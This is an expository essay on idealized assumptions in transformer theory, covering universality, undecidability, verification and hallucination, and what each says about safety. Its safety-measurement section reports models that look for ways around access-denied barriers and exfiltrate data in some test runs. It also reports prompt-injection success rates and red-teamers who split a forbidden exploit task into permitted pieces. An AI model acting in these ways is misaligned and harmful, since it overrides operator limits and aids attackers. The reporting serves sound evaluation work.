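# Idealized assumptions in the theory of language models and what they hide about safety

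## What does a theorem about a transformer prove, and what does it assume?

A transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. Because it is an exactly defined mathematical function, people can prove theorems about it, such as that some transformer can carry out any computation, that no transformer of a certain kind can count, or that every possible output has a prompt that produces it. People cite such theorems on both sides of arguments about whether language models can be made safe. How strongly a theorem supports either side depends on exactly what it claims and how closely the transformer in the proof resembles the systems people use.

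### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In the textbook version, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out in full, the model adds to each embedding a second list that encodes the token's position in the text. It then works only with the resulting lists, one per token, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a position-wise part.

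Attention moves information between positions. From the list at position i, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each by multiplying with a learned matrix. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to i, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad y_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

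Here d_k is the length of the query and key lists, and W_O is another learned matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into weights. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An exponential is never zero, so in exact arithmetic every earlier token gets a positive weight. A layer runs several of these attention heads in parallel and adds their results.

The position-wise part then treats each position separately. It multiplies that position's list by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Both parts add their result to the list that came in, so earlier information stays available. Real models also rescale the numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave this step out of their definition but warn that it can drastically change what the network can compute.

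After the last layer, the model takes the list at the final position, computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax again to get the probability that each token comes next. Decoding turns those probabilities into text. The program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. It may always pick the most probable token, or draw one at random, often after discarding the improbable ones. Many current models use this loop to write intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This makes them strictly more powerful than a single pass, so a limit proved for a single pass does not automatically apply to them.

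The learned numbers, or weights, come from training. In pretraining, an optimizer adjusts them so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that is meant to help and to turn down harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests the company ran before release, describes pretraining on web text, other datasets and text from other models, followed by post-training toward the values in a written constitution. The weights stay fixed during use.

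### One property, four claims

A theorem could relate a transformer to a desirable property, such as refusing every harmful request, in at least four ways.

- Some weights exist with which a transformer refuses every harmful request.
- Almost all weights give a transformer that refuses every harmful request.
- Any weights at the optimum of this training objective give a transformer that refuses every harmful request.
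- This trained model, with the weights in this file, refuses every harmful request.

It is easy to prove that some transformer refuses every harmful request, because the output scores can be fixed so that it refuses everything, including harmless requests such as one for a cake recipe. A more useful theorem also requires the model to answer every harmless request. Whether such a model exists is a question of expressivity, which concerns what some setting of the weights could compute. Proofs of this kind usually construct the weights by hand, and they don't guarantee that training would find them.

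Even when a theorem proves that a transformer can compute something, training often doesn't find the weights that do it. In *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, Lin and Barcelo (2025) give the standard example of parity, the task of deciding whether a given token occurs an even number of times in a text. A softmax transformer can compute parity, but ordinary training has extreme difficulty reaching high accuracy on it, probably because changing any single token can flip the answer. Researchers call what training can find learnability. Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues note in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a July 2025 seminar, that there is much less formal work on learnability than on what transformers can compute.

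The same report gives an example of this gap. One participant had trained small transformers on two toy languages. In one, a string is followed by a copy of itself; in the other, every symbol appears twice in a row. The networks learned either language quickly, but on a mixture of the two they took about eight times as long to learn the copying. Lack of expressive power cannot explain the delay, because the networks' four layers were more than enough for both tasks. Training first on copying alone brought the time back down to roughly what one would expect. These are tiny networks trained on synthetic strings, so the factor of eight does not carry over to commercial models.

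A negative result proves that no weights in some class of transformers can do a task. It covers every trained model in that class, because a trained model is one setting of the weights. This may be part of why *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found theories more accurate when they predict that a task is hard than when they predict that it is easy.

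Technically, "almost all" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution avoid them with probability 1. An "almost all" claim about refusal is plainly false, since a transformer with random weights prints gibberish. Such claims are better suited to structural properties, such as whether two different prompts can ever produce exactly the same internal state. But a computer can store only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has zero volume, so every model anyone has run could in principle be an exception. There is usually no reason to suspect this, but ruling it out takes a separate argument.

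A claim about the optimum describes a model with the best achievable score on some training objective, such as a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering the rest. Whether this model refuses everything it should depends on what the objective covers. If the reward never scores responses to requests in Welsh, the model can respond to them in any way and still be optimal. A real model may also differ from the optimum, since training stops after finitely many steps on finite data.

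A user would want the claim about this trained model, which none of the other claims implies. It is also the hardest to prove. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens, so nobody can check them one by one, and a proof would have to account for billions of learned parameters.

### Safety as developers measure it

All four claims also assume a definition of "harmful". *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) treats safety as a plural concept that varies with the domain, the law and local norms. That seems right, and it makes it hard to define a single set of forbidden outputs for use in a theorem. Developers work around this by measuring several narrower things.

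The most familiar example is how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful prompts, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, where the response did not help with the harm. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% as a bare model and 99.53% with the same weights and the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator places before the conversation. Anthropic also counts refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests as a bare model and 0.34% with the system prompt.

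Another measure is how well the model keeps to the operator's rules, and the result depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a 99.99% success rate at resisting users who try to override higher-ranking instructions. In a different test, where the model met a barrier such as an access-denied error in the middle of a task, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor. In simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions, Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 4.3%.

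None of these figures measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The test sets are deliberately made up of hard cases, and OpenAI warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. To get closer to real use, OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The company acknowledges that this result reflects use by its own staff more than use by customers.

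Measuring request by request can also miss harm, because a model could refuse every request that is harmful on its own and still contribute to harm. Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Claude Fable 5.1, with its safeguards on, to reproduce known software exploits. In ten sessions they split the forbidden task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows individually, such as a bug fix and a test for it. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, and in each of the four a weaker model did the critical steps.

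Interpreting all these numbers requires distinguishing average-case from worst-case claims. An average-case claim has the form "on requests drawn from this distribution, the model does harm with probability at most ε", so the number changes with the distribution. A worst-case claim has the form "there is no request on which the model does harm". It needs no distribution, and a single counterexample disproves it, but no number of passed tests can prove it. If a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a true failure rate of about 0.3%, and that bound holds only for requests of the same kind. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra never attacked a planted decoy, but the company similarly cautions that this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

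Developers report figures of both sorts, and some in between. Astra withstood 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. That figure is an average over individual attacks. On a different set of attacks, from the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5%. We can't derive either number from the other because the attacks differ, but repetition alone makes a large difference. If every attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

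Theorems about what transformers can compute are mostly worst-case claims. A theorem that no transformer of some class can recognise all harmful requests would mean that each one errs on at least one text. This could be true even if the error occurred only once in a trillion requests. An error that rare hardly matters for accidents, but it matters a great deal if an attacker can find the request that causes it.

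### What the proofs idealize

Results about expressivity are touchy about details. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists some of the choices that can change them, among them the type of attention, the precision of the numbers, the way the model encodes position, and whether it may write a chain of thought. For safety, these idealizations matter most:

- Many proofs let the network calculate with unlimited precision, whereas hardware stores every number in a limited number of bits.
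- Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, which picks out only the highest-scoring position or positions, or with uniform attention, which weights all positions equally, because the exponentials in softmax are awkward to analyse.
- The network in a proof usually accepts texts of any length, while a real model has a fixed context window of, say, 256,000 tokens.
- Some proofs let a user feed in any list of numbers, but a person who types can only choose among the embeddings of existing tokens.
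- Claims about an optimum presuppose that training reaches it.
- Learning theory classically assumes plentiful examples drawn independently from one distribution, which, as Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, point out, is not what text from the web looks like.
- The theorem describes a bare network, while a product surrounds it with system prompts, filters and permission checks, some of which can enforce a rule whatever the network outputs.

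Nearly every theorem relies on at least one of these assumptions, but it would be a logical mistake to reject them all for that reason. Suppose a proof derives conclusion B from assumption A, and A is false of a deployed model. B may still be true of that model, but the proof is no longer a reason to believe it. Another proof or a measurement is needed to find out whether the theorem transfers, meaning that its conclusion also holds for the deployed system.

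A limit proved for hard attention, where each attention head selects exactly one position, may or may not hold for practical models, which use softmax attention. For example, no hard-attention transformer can compute parity on texts of every length. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) also proves its limits for hard attention, and a reviewer asked what they implied for softmax. The reply was a short proof that any softmax transformer with a fixed number of bits, a fixed width and bounded position encodings can be reproduced by some hard-attention transformer. Softmax transformers that meet these conditions therefore share every limit of hard attention, including the one on parity, even though the limits were proved under an assumption that is false of them. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) relies on a similar result.

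But the conclusion fails if precision is unlimited, because a softmax transformer with position encodings can then compute parity, as Lin and Barcelo point out. The argument also transfers only limits, so a proof that hard attention can do something doesn't show that softmax attention can.

The limit on parity still assumes unbounded length, since it applies to a single network that must be right on texts of every length. If the length is capped, a large enough network can get every text right, so the theorem rules out less than it appears to for a model with a fixed context window.

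## What follows for safety from proofs that transformers are universal?

Universality theorems prove that a class of transformers, or one transformer with varying prompts, can approximate or compute every function in some large class. That large class may include harmful functions. Whether this means that nobody can make a language model safe, or at least that nobody can check that it is, depends on whether the theorem lets the weights or the prompt vary, and on where the harmful function comes from.

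### A new network for each function

In the first proof that transformers can approximate every function in a large class, the weights depend on the function being approximated. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Are Transformers Universal Approximators of Sequence-to-Sequence Functions?* for continuous functions that turn a sequence of n vectors into another sequence of n vectors, restricted to a bounded region. For any such function and any tolerance above zero, there is a transformer whose average error over the region is within that tolerance.

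The proof builds something like a lookup table. It cuts the region into small cubes, uses attention layers to give each cube its own code number, and the position-wise layers to turn each code number into the right output. This table is impractically large. For a text of 20 tokens with 100 numbers per token, cutting the range of each number into just 10 pieces gives 10^2000 cubes, and the network's depth grows with the number of cubes. The proof also fixes the length of the text in advance and assumes exact arithmetic.

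The theorem applies equally to safe and harmful policies. Once somebody has decided which requests are harmful, the same construction could tabulate a policy that refuses all of them up to the chosen length and answers everything else, or a policy that does the opposite. So a perfectly safe transformer exists in theory, but the theorem doesn't tell us what training will produce.

Pérez and colleagues (2019) instead let the network write any number of intermediate steps, and proved that transformers are then Turing-complete, meaning that they can imitate every Turing machine. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. By the Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any algorithm. The proof uses hard attention and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the computation. *Big Bird*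 (2020), which extends the result to a form of attention that needs less computation, calls the assumption of arbitrary precision unrealistic.

Later work has weakened these assumptions without removing them. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) replaces hard attention with softmax, but multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, because ordinary softmax cannot keep its weight concentrated on a few positions as the text grows. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reduces the numerical precision needed. If the network computes its attention weights exactly and rounds everything else, the exponents of its numbers need only about log log log *n* bits for a text of length *n*, which is practically constant.

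### One network, many prompts

People use one trained model for many tasks by changing the prompt. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any computable function this way. For each function, there is a finite prompt, the same for all inputs, such that when the transformer reads the prompt followed by an input, it eventually writes the function's value for that input.

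The prompt is a program. Qiu and colleagues designed a tiny programming language for an imaginary machine with two tapes, A and B, whose cells hold 0 or 1. An instruction can halt the machine, move a tape's head by one cell, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell holds. For example, this program flips the current cell of tape A:

- Instruction 0: if the cell on A holds 1, go to instruction 3.
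- Instruction 1: write 1 on A.
- Instruction 2: halt.
- Instruction 3: write 0 on A.
- Instruction 4: halt.

Qiu and colleagues then set the transformer's weights by hand so that it executes whatever program the prompt contains. The transformer has no tapes, so it uses its chain of thought as a log of the steps so far, from which it can reconstruct the machine's current state. A computation that takes a Turing machine t steps takes the transformer only on the order of t log t steps. The proof assumes hard attention, exact arithmetic and no cap on the number of steps.

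Does every harmful output then have a prompt? For this transformer it does, in the same sense in which a laptop can print any text once somebody types in a program that prints it. But the hand-built weights contain no knowledge of pathogens or software exploits. A prompt that makes this transformer print dangerous instructions has to contain them in some compressed form, or else contain a program that searches for them, which would run far faster on an ordinary computer. Jailbreaks are worrying for a different reason: a trained model may have knowledge or skills that the user lacks, and a short prompt might release them. Universality has little bearing on that. (Whether every output of a trained model has some input that produces it is a separate question, with its own theorems.)

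An obvious objection to Qiu and colleagues' construction is that nobody trains such weights. Hsu and Lai (2026) avoid this objection in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* by using an untrained network. It has a single softmax attention head between an input map and an output map, and all its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution. They prove that for any function that is defined on a bounded smooth surface and doesn't change too abruptly, with probability 1 some prompt makes this network approximate it.

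Their construction uses a likeness between attention and an old statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. To estimate f(x), this method takes n sample points x_i with known values y_i and averages the values, with more weight on samples close to x:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}$$

The number h sets how fast the weight falls off with distance. Softmax attention also computes an average with exponential weights, and it can be made to match this one. The squared distance in the exponent equals ‖x‖² − 2x·x_i + ‖x_i‖². The term ‖x‖² is the same for every sample, so its factor cancels from the fraction. The remaining weights depend on x only through a dot product, which attention already computes. For each sample, Hsu and Lai solve a system of linear equations to find a prompt vector with the right key and value. If the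 model's weights are random, the system almost surely has a solution.

So the prompt is a table of the function's values, and the network only averages them. This makes the result less alarming than it sounds, because whoever writes the prompt supplies everything specific to the function.

The result still assumes a soft prompt, meaning a list of freely chosen vectors instead of typed tokens. The vectors have to get larger as the prompt gets longer. On a ten-dimensional surface, even for the smoothest functions in the class, the bound on the error shrinks like n^(−1/6), where n is the prompt length, so halving the bound takes a prompt 64 times as long. The theorem covers one layer that takes in one point and returns one number, not a deep language model.

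### How much can a prompt teach?

The length of a prompt also limits what it can teach a fixed network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, so prompts of 1,000 tokens can pick out at most about 2^16,600 different behaviours. A set of 20,000 yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2^20,000 ways, so prompts of this length can produce only a tiny fraction of them, whatever the model.

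Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove a version of this for soft prompts, where plain counting fails because there are infinitely many vectors. They assume that all vectors have length at most r. The transformer's output then changes by at most L times as much as the prompt does, for some constant L, so prompts that are close enough together count as one. Take prompts of m_p vectors, each a list of d numbers, and k question–answer pairs of m vectors each. The share of all possible answer lists that some prompt can produce, to within an error ε, is at most

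$$\left[\frac{(3Lr/\varepsilon)^{m_p}}{(r/3\varepsilon)^{mk}}\right]^d$$

Once k exceeds a constant times m_p/m, this share shrinks exponentially. So the number of pairs a model can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Meyer and colleagues also prove a cap that holds for prompts of any length.

This is compatible with the universality theorems. Qiu and colleagues let the prompt grow with the complexity of the function and use many steps of hard attention, whose output can jump when its input barely changes. Hsu and Lai let the prompt vectors grow without limit.

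Meyer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, if two questions end in the same token, then for most pairs of required answers no prompt can make a one-layer transformer give both. Despite appearances, this does not contradict Hsu and Lai's result, because in their network the question itself is the last token and the answer is a single number instead of a long vector.

Still, universality can mean very little at realistic sizes. Meyer and colleagues calculated that an earlier universality construction would need a prompt of length more than 10^(10^640) to memorise two question–answer pairs of two vectors each, with embeddings the size of those in BERT, a small early language model.

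The bound does not protect against jailbreaks. It limits how much new information a prompt can give a model, but a prompt may need very little information, in principle as little as a single bit, to switch on behaviour that the weights already contain.

### A universal computer, checked rule by rule

The networks in these proofs are hand-built, random or arbitrary. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) proved universality for a commercial model, gemini-1.5-pro-001, by testing it.

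The proof starts from a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and 2 symbols, which can run any program encoded on its tape. It then translates this machine into a Lag system, an old model of computation that keeps its memory in a string of symbols. At each step, the system finds the rule for the first two symbols in the string, appends the one or two symbols that the rule prescribes to the end, and deletes the first symbol. The translated machine has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules.

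Schuurmans and colleagues put the full list of rules into a system prompt. A simple loop then shows the model two symbols at a time and appends its answer to the string. With randomness switched off, the model answered correctly for all 2,027 rules. The simulation involves no other cases, so this proves that the loop would run any program correctly for any length of time, as long as the model keeps answering the same way. Proofs about a trained model with its actual weights are rare, and this one works only because the task reduces to 2,027 cases.

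However, the model itself only looks up a pair of symbols in a list in its prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each token from the previous three, can do this too. The unlimited memory is in the loop, outside the model's context window. The resulting computer is also very slow. With 100 symbols in memory, moving the simulated tape head one cell to the right takes 980,400 calls to the model. If the model made a mistake on one call in a million, this move would go wrong more than 60% of the time.

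In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) found a system prompt that makes the open model Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct execute all 1,857 rules of a smaller Lag system. They then got small untrained networks to execute the same rules. An untrained network can't follow written rules, so they trained a codebook that translates the symbols into inputs for which the random network gives the right outputs. This worked for several types of network above a certain size. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but isn't the source of its computational power.

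A model is already universal before training, when it can't write a sentence, so universality cannot distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

### Is safety undecidable?

A more serious argument relies on undecidability. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of the function a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

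No checker can decide for every program whether it ever prints harmful text. If one could, it would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints something harmful. The new program prints harmful text exactly when P halts, so the checker's answer would tell us whether P halts.

Prompts act as programs for Qiu and colleagues' transformer, so by the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide, for every prompt, whether this transformer will ever write something harmful in response. The slogan that AI safety is undecidable comes from this result.

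Some safety checks remain possible even for an idealized transformer that can run any program. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. A checker can still approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, though it will also reject some harmless ones. Engineers can also write a program together with a proof that it is safe. A filter can inspect each finished piece of text before the user sees it, which doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

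In *Jailbreak Paradox*, a paper they mark as work in progress, Rao, Choudhury and Aditya (2024) claim a result that would rule out such filters. Their first theorem is that for some language models, no jailbreak classifier can achieve arbitrarily good accuracy. They compare their proof to undecidability results, but it doesn't use Rice's theorem. They consider the most powerful model that somebody can jailbreak, where power means accuracy and alignment. If this model had a good classifier, its developers could attach the classifier and return a safe refusal whenever it flagged a jailbreak. The combined model would be more powerful than the original, which contradicts the assumption.

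I don't think this proof works.

If the classifier is perfect, nobody can jailbreak the combined model, so it may well be more powerful than every model that somebody can jailbreak. If the classifier is imperfect, the argument needs a most powerful jailbreakable model to exist, and Rao and colleagues give no reason to believe that one does. There might always be a more powerful one, just as every number below 1 has a larger number between it and 1. They are right that harm lacks a fixed definition, but that is a problem for any classifier and is unrelated to computability.

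Their second theorem is that a weaker model can never detect all jailbreaks of a stronger one. They define the stronger model as one that is at least as good at everything and better at at least one thing. The theorem doesn't follow, because the stronger model could be better only at chess and both models could be equally good at spotting jailbreaks.

The accompanying experiment used three jailbreak prompts in Tamil and three models that are now old. GPT-4o correctly judged all six responses from the two weaker models, but only one of its own three. Tamil-Llama, a much weaker model, also correctly judged one of GPT-4o's three. Three prompts are too few to support a general conclusion.

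Rice's theorem does not apply to a deployed model, because the model is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of 256,000, there are about 10^1,280,000 possible contexts. Somebody could in principle run the model on every one and record what it can produce. That procedure would end, so whether the model can produce harmful output is decidable, given a fixed definition of harm. Tools and a disk to write on add to the number of possible states, but they don't make it infinite.

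*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every input. This is infeasible when the possible inputs outnumber the atoms in the universe, of which there are about 10^80. The practical question is whether a verifier that can read the weights does much better.

### What would it cost to check?

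*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* shows that, for transformers with hard attention and inputs of any length, it is decidable whether a transformer accepts at least one text and whether two transformers accept the same texts. For safety, "accepts" could mean "responds harmfully to". Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, so they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the problem. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for them takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

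The difficulty arises because a small transformer can accept only very long texts. For example, it might accept only texts like 0000a#0001b#0010a#…, in which a four-digit binary counter goes up by one each time until it reaches 1111. Attention can check this by comparing each counter value with the previous one, and each extra digit doubles the length of the text.

The proof places many such rows one after another. Attention can find the most recent earlier occurrence of the same counter value, so the transformer can also compare each entry with the one above it. A text can then record a whole computation, row by row, and the transformer can check the record. The shortest text the transformer accepts can therefore have at least 2^(2^n) symbols, even though the transformer's size grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, that is about 10^308 symbols.

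Such a text would be too long for any context window, so it doesn't threaten a deployed model. Capping the length also makes the problem easier. Deciding whether an offending text exists is then in NP, because running the model on a proposed text is enough to check it. But nobody knows a fast general method for the hardest problems in NP, so a cap doesn't make verification practical.

The theorem also covers only the worst case over transformers, so a particular trained model might be easier to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* suggests looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters. The theorem doesn't automatically transfer to softmax attention either. Hard-attention transformers can reproduce fixed-precision softmax transformers, but a problem that is hard for the larger hard-attention class may be easier for the softmax one. The paper cites a somewhat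 weaker hardness result by Sälzer and colleagues for fixed-precision transformers that mix soft and hard attention. Sälzer and colleagues also proved that verification becomes undecidable again for softmax transformers without position encodings if their precision can grow without limit.

Engineers have built practical verification tools for simpler networks, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes the work on transformers so far as sparse. Agarwal and colleagues try to make progress with weighted automata, which are finite-state machines whose transitions carry numbers, so they can assign a probability to every text. Unlike transformers, they have well-understood algorithms for checking equivalence and other properties.

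Agarwal and colleagues first rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads a text token by token and keeps running totals for the attention average. They tabulate this network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to some maximum length. They then use standard linear algebra to extract an approximate automaton from the table.

The main obstacle is the size of the table, which has about 10^20 entries even with a vocabulary of 100,000 and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the table grows exponentially and have not run the method on a real transformer. One step of the reduction is also awkward, because the recurrent network needs the last token's query to compute its running totals before it has read that token.

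They add a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is within a distance ε of a known automaton's. Passing it would give an average-case guarantee. Two distributions at distance ε can differ by ε/2 in the probability of harmful text, so a model could pass even if it sometimes produces harmful text and the automaton never does.

### How often does an inevitable error happen?

A dispute about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods, depends on the same difference between worst case and average case. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) represent the truth as a computable function f that gives the correct answer to every text, and count any answer that differs from f's as a hallucination. They prove that for any list of models that an algorithm can enumerate, there is some f on which every model in the list hallucinates.

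The proof is a diagonal argument. It numbers all texts s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, numbers the models in the same way, and defines f(s_i) as some answer that none of the first i models gives to s_i. Model 7 is therefore wrong about s₇ and every text after it. The list can include every version of a model that training could produce, so more training doesn't help. But this f is an odd sort of truth, since it is defined only to differ from the models' answers.

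Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but argue, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, that a model can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still hardly ever be wrong in use. Suppose that 99.9% of requests are at most 10,000 tokens long. Only finitely many such requests are possible, so a large enough model could in principle answer them all correctly. It would then hallucinate on at most 0.1% of requests, even if it were wrong about every longer one. The same reasoning works for any target rate above zero, because we can always choose a length that few enough requests exceed. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that enough high-quality training data can make hallucinations negligibly rare.

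This reply also relies on idealizations. There are about 10^50,000 possible requests of up to 10,000 tokens, the data needed could be far more than anyone will ever have, and the requests a model receives in use must resemble those in its training data. So the reply doesn't show that real models will stop hallucinating, only that the inevitability theorem can't explain why they hallucinate as often as they do.

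Both arguments also hold if f gives an acceptable response instead of a true one. Some unacceptable responses may then be inevitable but so rare that ordinary users never see them, though an attacker may still find them.

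## Do expressivity theorems predict what trained models can do?

Universality theorems assume that a network can have as many layers, as long a prompt or as many intermediate steps as it needs. Other theorems assume a network of fixed size that makes a single pass over the text, and establish which tasks it can do. A real model produces each token in much this way, so these theorems should be better guides to what it can do, but their predictions often disagree. Altabaa and colleagues derived predictions from seven such theories for 19 simple tasks and compared them with results from trained transformers.

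### Seven theories

Each theory classifies a task as easy if, roughly, one transformer of fixed size can do it for inputs of every length, and as hard otherwise. Two of the theories describe transformers as circuits, which are fixed networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another.

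- Star-free assumes hard attention with one position per head, and lets information flow only forward through the text. Such networks can recognise patterns in the order of symbols, but they cannot count in cycles, for example to tell odd from even.
- AC0 also assumes hard attention, but lets information flow in both directions. It covers whatever circuits of constant depth can do with AND, OR and NOT gates.
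- TC0 allows soft attention and adds gates that test whether a weighted sum passes a threshold, so its circuits can count.
- C-RASP is a small programming language. Its programs can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far have some property.
- MPC, short for massively parallel computation, treats the network as a set of machines that exchange short messages for a fixed number of rounds. Between rounds, each machine can do unlimited computation.
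- BAPO, short for bounded attention prefix oracle, cuts the text in two. A task is easy if the second part, a short summary of the first part and a few tokens from it are always enough to work out the answer.
- Sensitivity is the only one of the seven about learnability. It predicts that training will fail if the number of symbols that could each flip the answer grows in proportion to the length of the input.

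Whether a verdict of "easy" or "hard" is a theorem or a guess depends on the theory. TC0 is an upper bound, because its circuits can reproduce every softmax transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. No such transformer can do a task that is beyond TC0 circuits, but it may also be unable to do a task that they can do. C-RASP is a lower bound, because every C-RASP program translates into a softmax transformer. A program for a task therefore proves that some transformer can do it, but the lack of a program proves nothing about softmax transformers. No theorem connects BAPO to transformers. Altabaa and colleagues set these differences aside and treated every verdict as a prediction.

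C-RASP predicts that only 7 of the 19 tasks are easy, the fewest of any theory, followed by Star-free with 8. TC0 and MPC each predict that 17 are easy. The other two tasks involve deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of links, and even the predictions that these are hard depend on unproved conjectures about circuits.

### Three experiments

The tasks include checking whether all bits in a string are 1, looking up the symbol at a given position, adding binary numbers, keeping track of nested brackets, and checking whether a list of links contains a particular link.

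In the first experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers from scratch, separately for each task and each input size from 8 to 256. They called a task easy if at least one of five training runs reached a score of 90% at size 256, on a scale where the best constant guess scores 0%. For a balanced yes-or-no question, a score of 90% means that 95% of answers are correct.

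The second experiment tested length generalization, which is success on inputs longer than any in training. Networks trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 were tested on sizes up to 256. Length generalization depends heavily on how a network encodes position, so the experiment covered three network sizes, each with nine ways of encoding position, for 27 configurations.

The third used five pretrained models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt explained the task and gave three solved examples. Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning off because the theories describe a single pass. They graded a task as easy if at least one model reached 90% at size 128.

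The table shows how many predictions matched the results. Some tasks did not fit every experiment, and Sensitivity applies only to some of the tasks. For comparison, the last row gives the score for predicting that every task is hard.

| Theory | Small transformers, same size in training and test | Small transformers, longer inputs in test | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
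| AC0 | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

C-RASP predicted the small transformers' performance well. But the pretrained models failed 15 of the 17 tasks, so predicting that every task is hard is more accurate for them than any of the seven theories. The two tasks the pretrained models passed both essentially require finding a single item in a list.

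"Hard" in this experiment means that no model reached the threshold at size 128. On some tasks, such as looking up a symbol, the models had some success with shorter inputs. All five models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model might pass more of the tasks.

The seven theories made 40 predictions of "hard", of which 34 were right in the first experiment and 38 were right for the pretrained models. Of their predictions of "easy", 47 out of 83 were right in the first experiment, but only 11 out of 69 were right for the pretrained models. Almost everything was hard for the pretrained models, so correct predictions of "hard" for those models are only weak evidence for the theories.

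### Majority, parity and retrieval

A score also doesn't show whether a theory was right for the right reason. Three of the tasks illustrate this.

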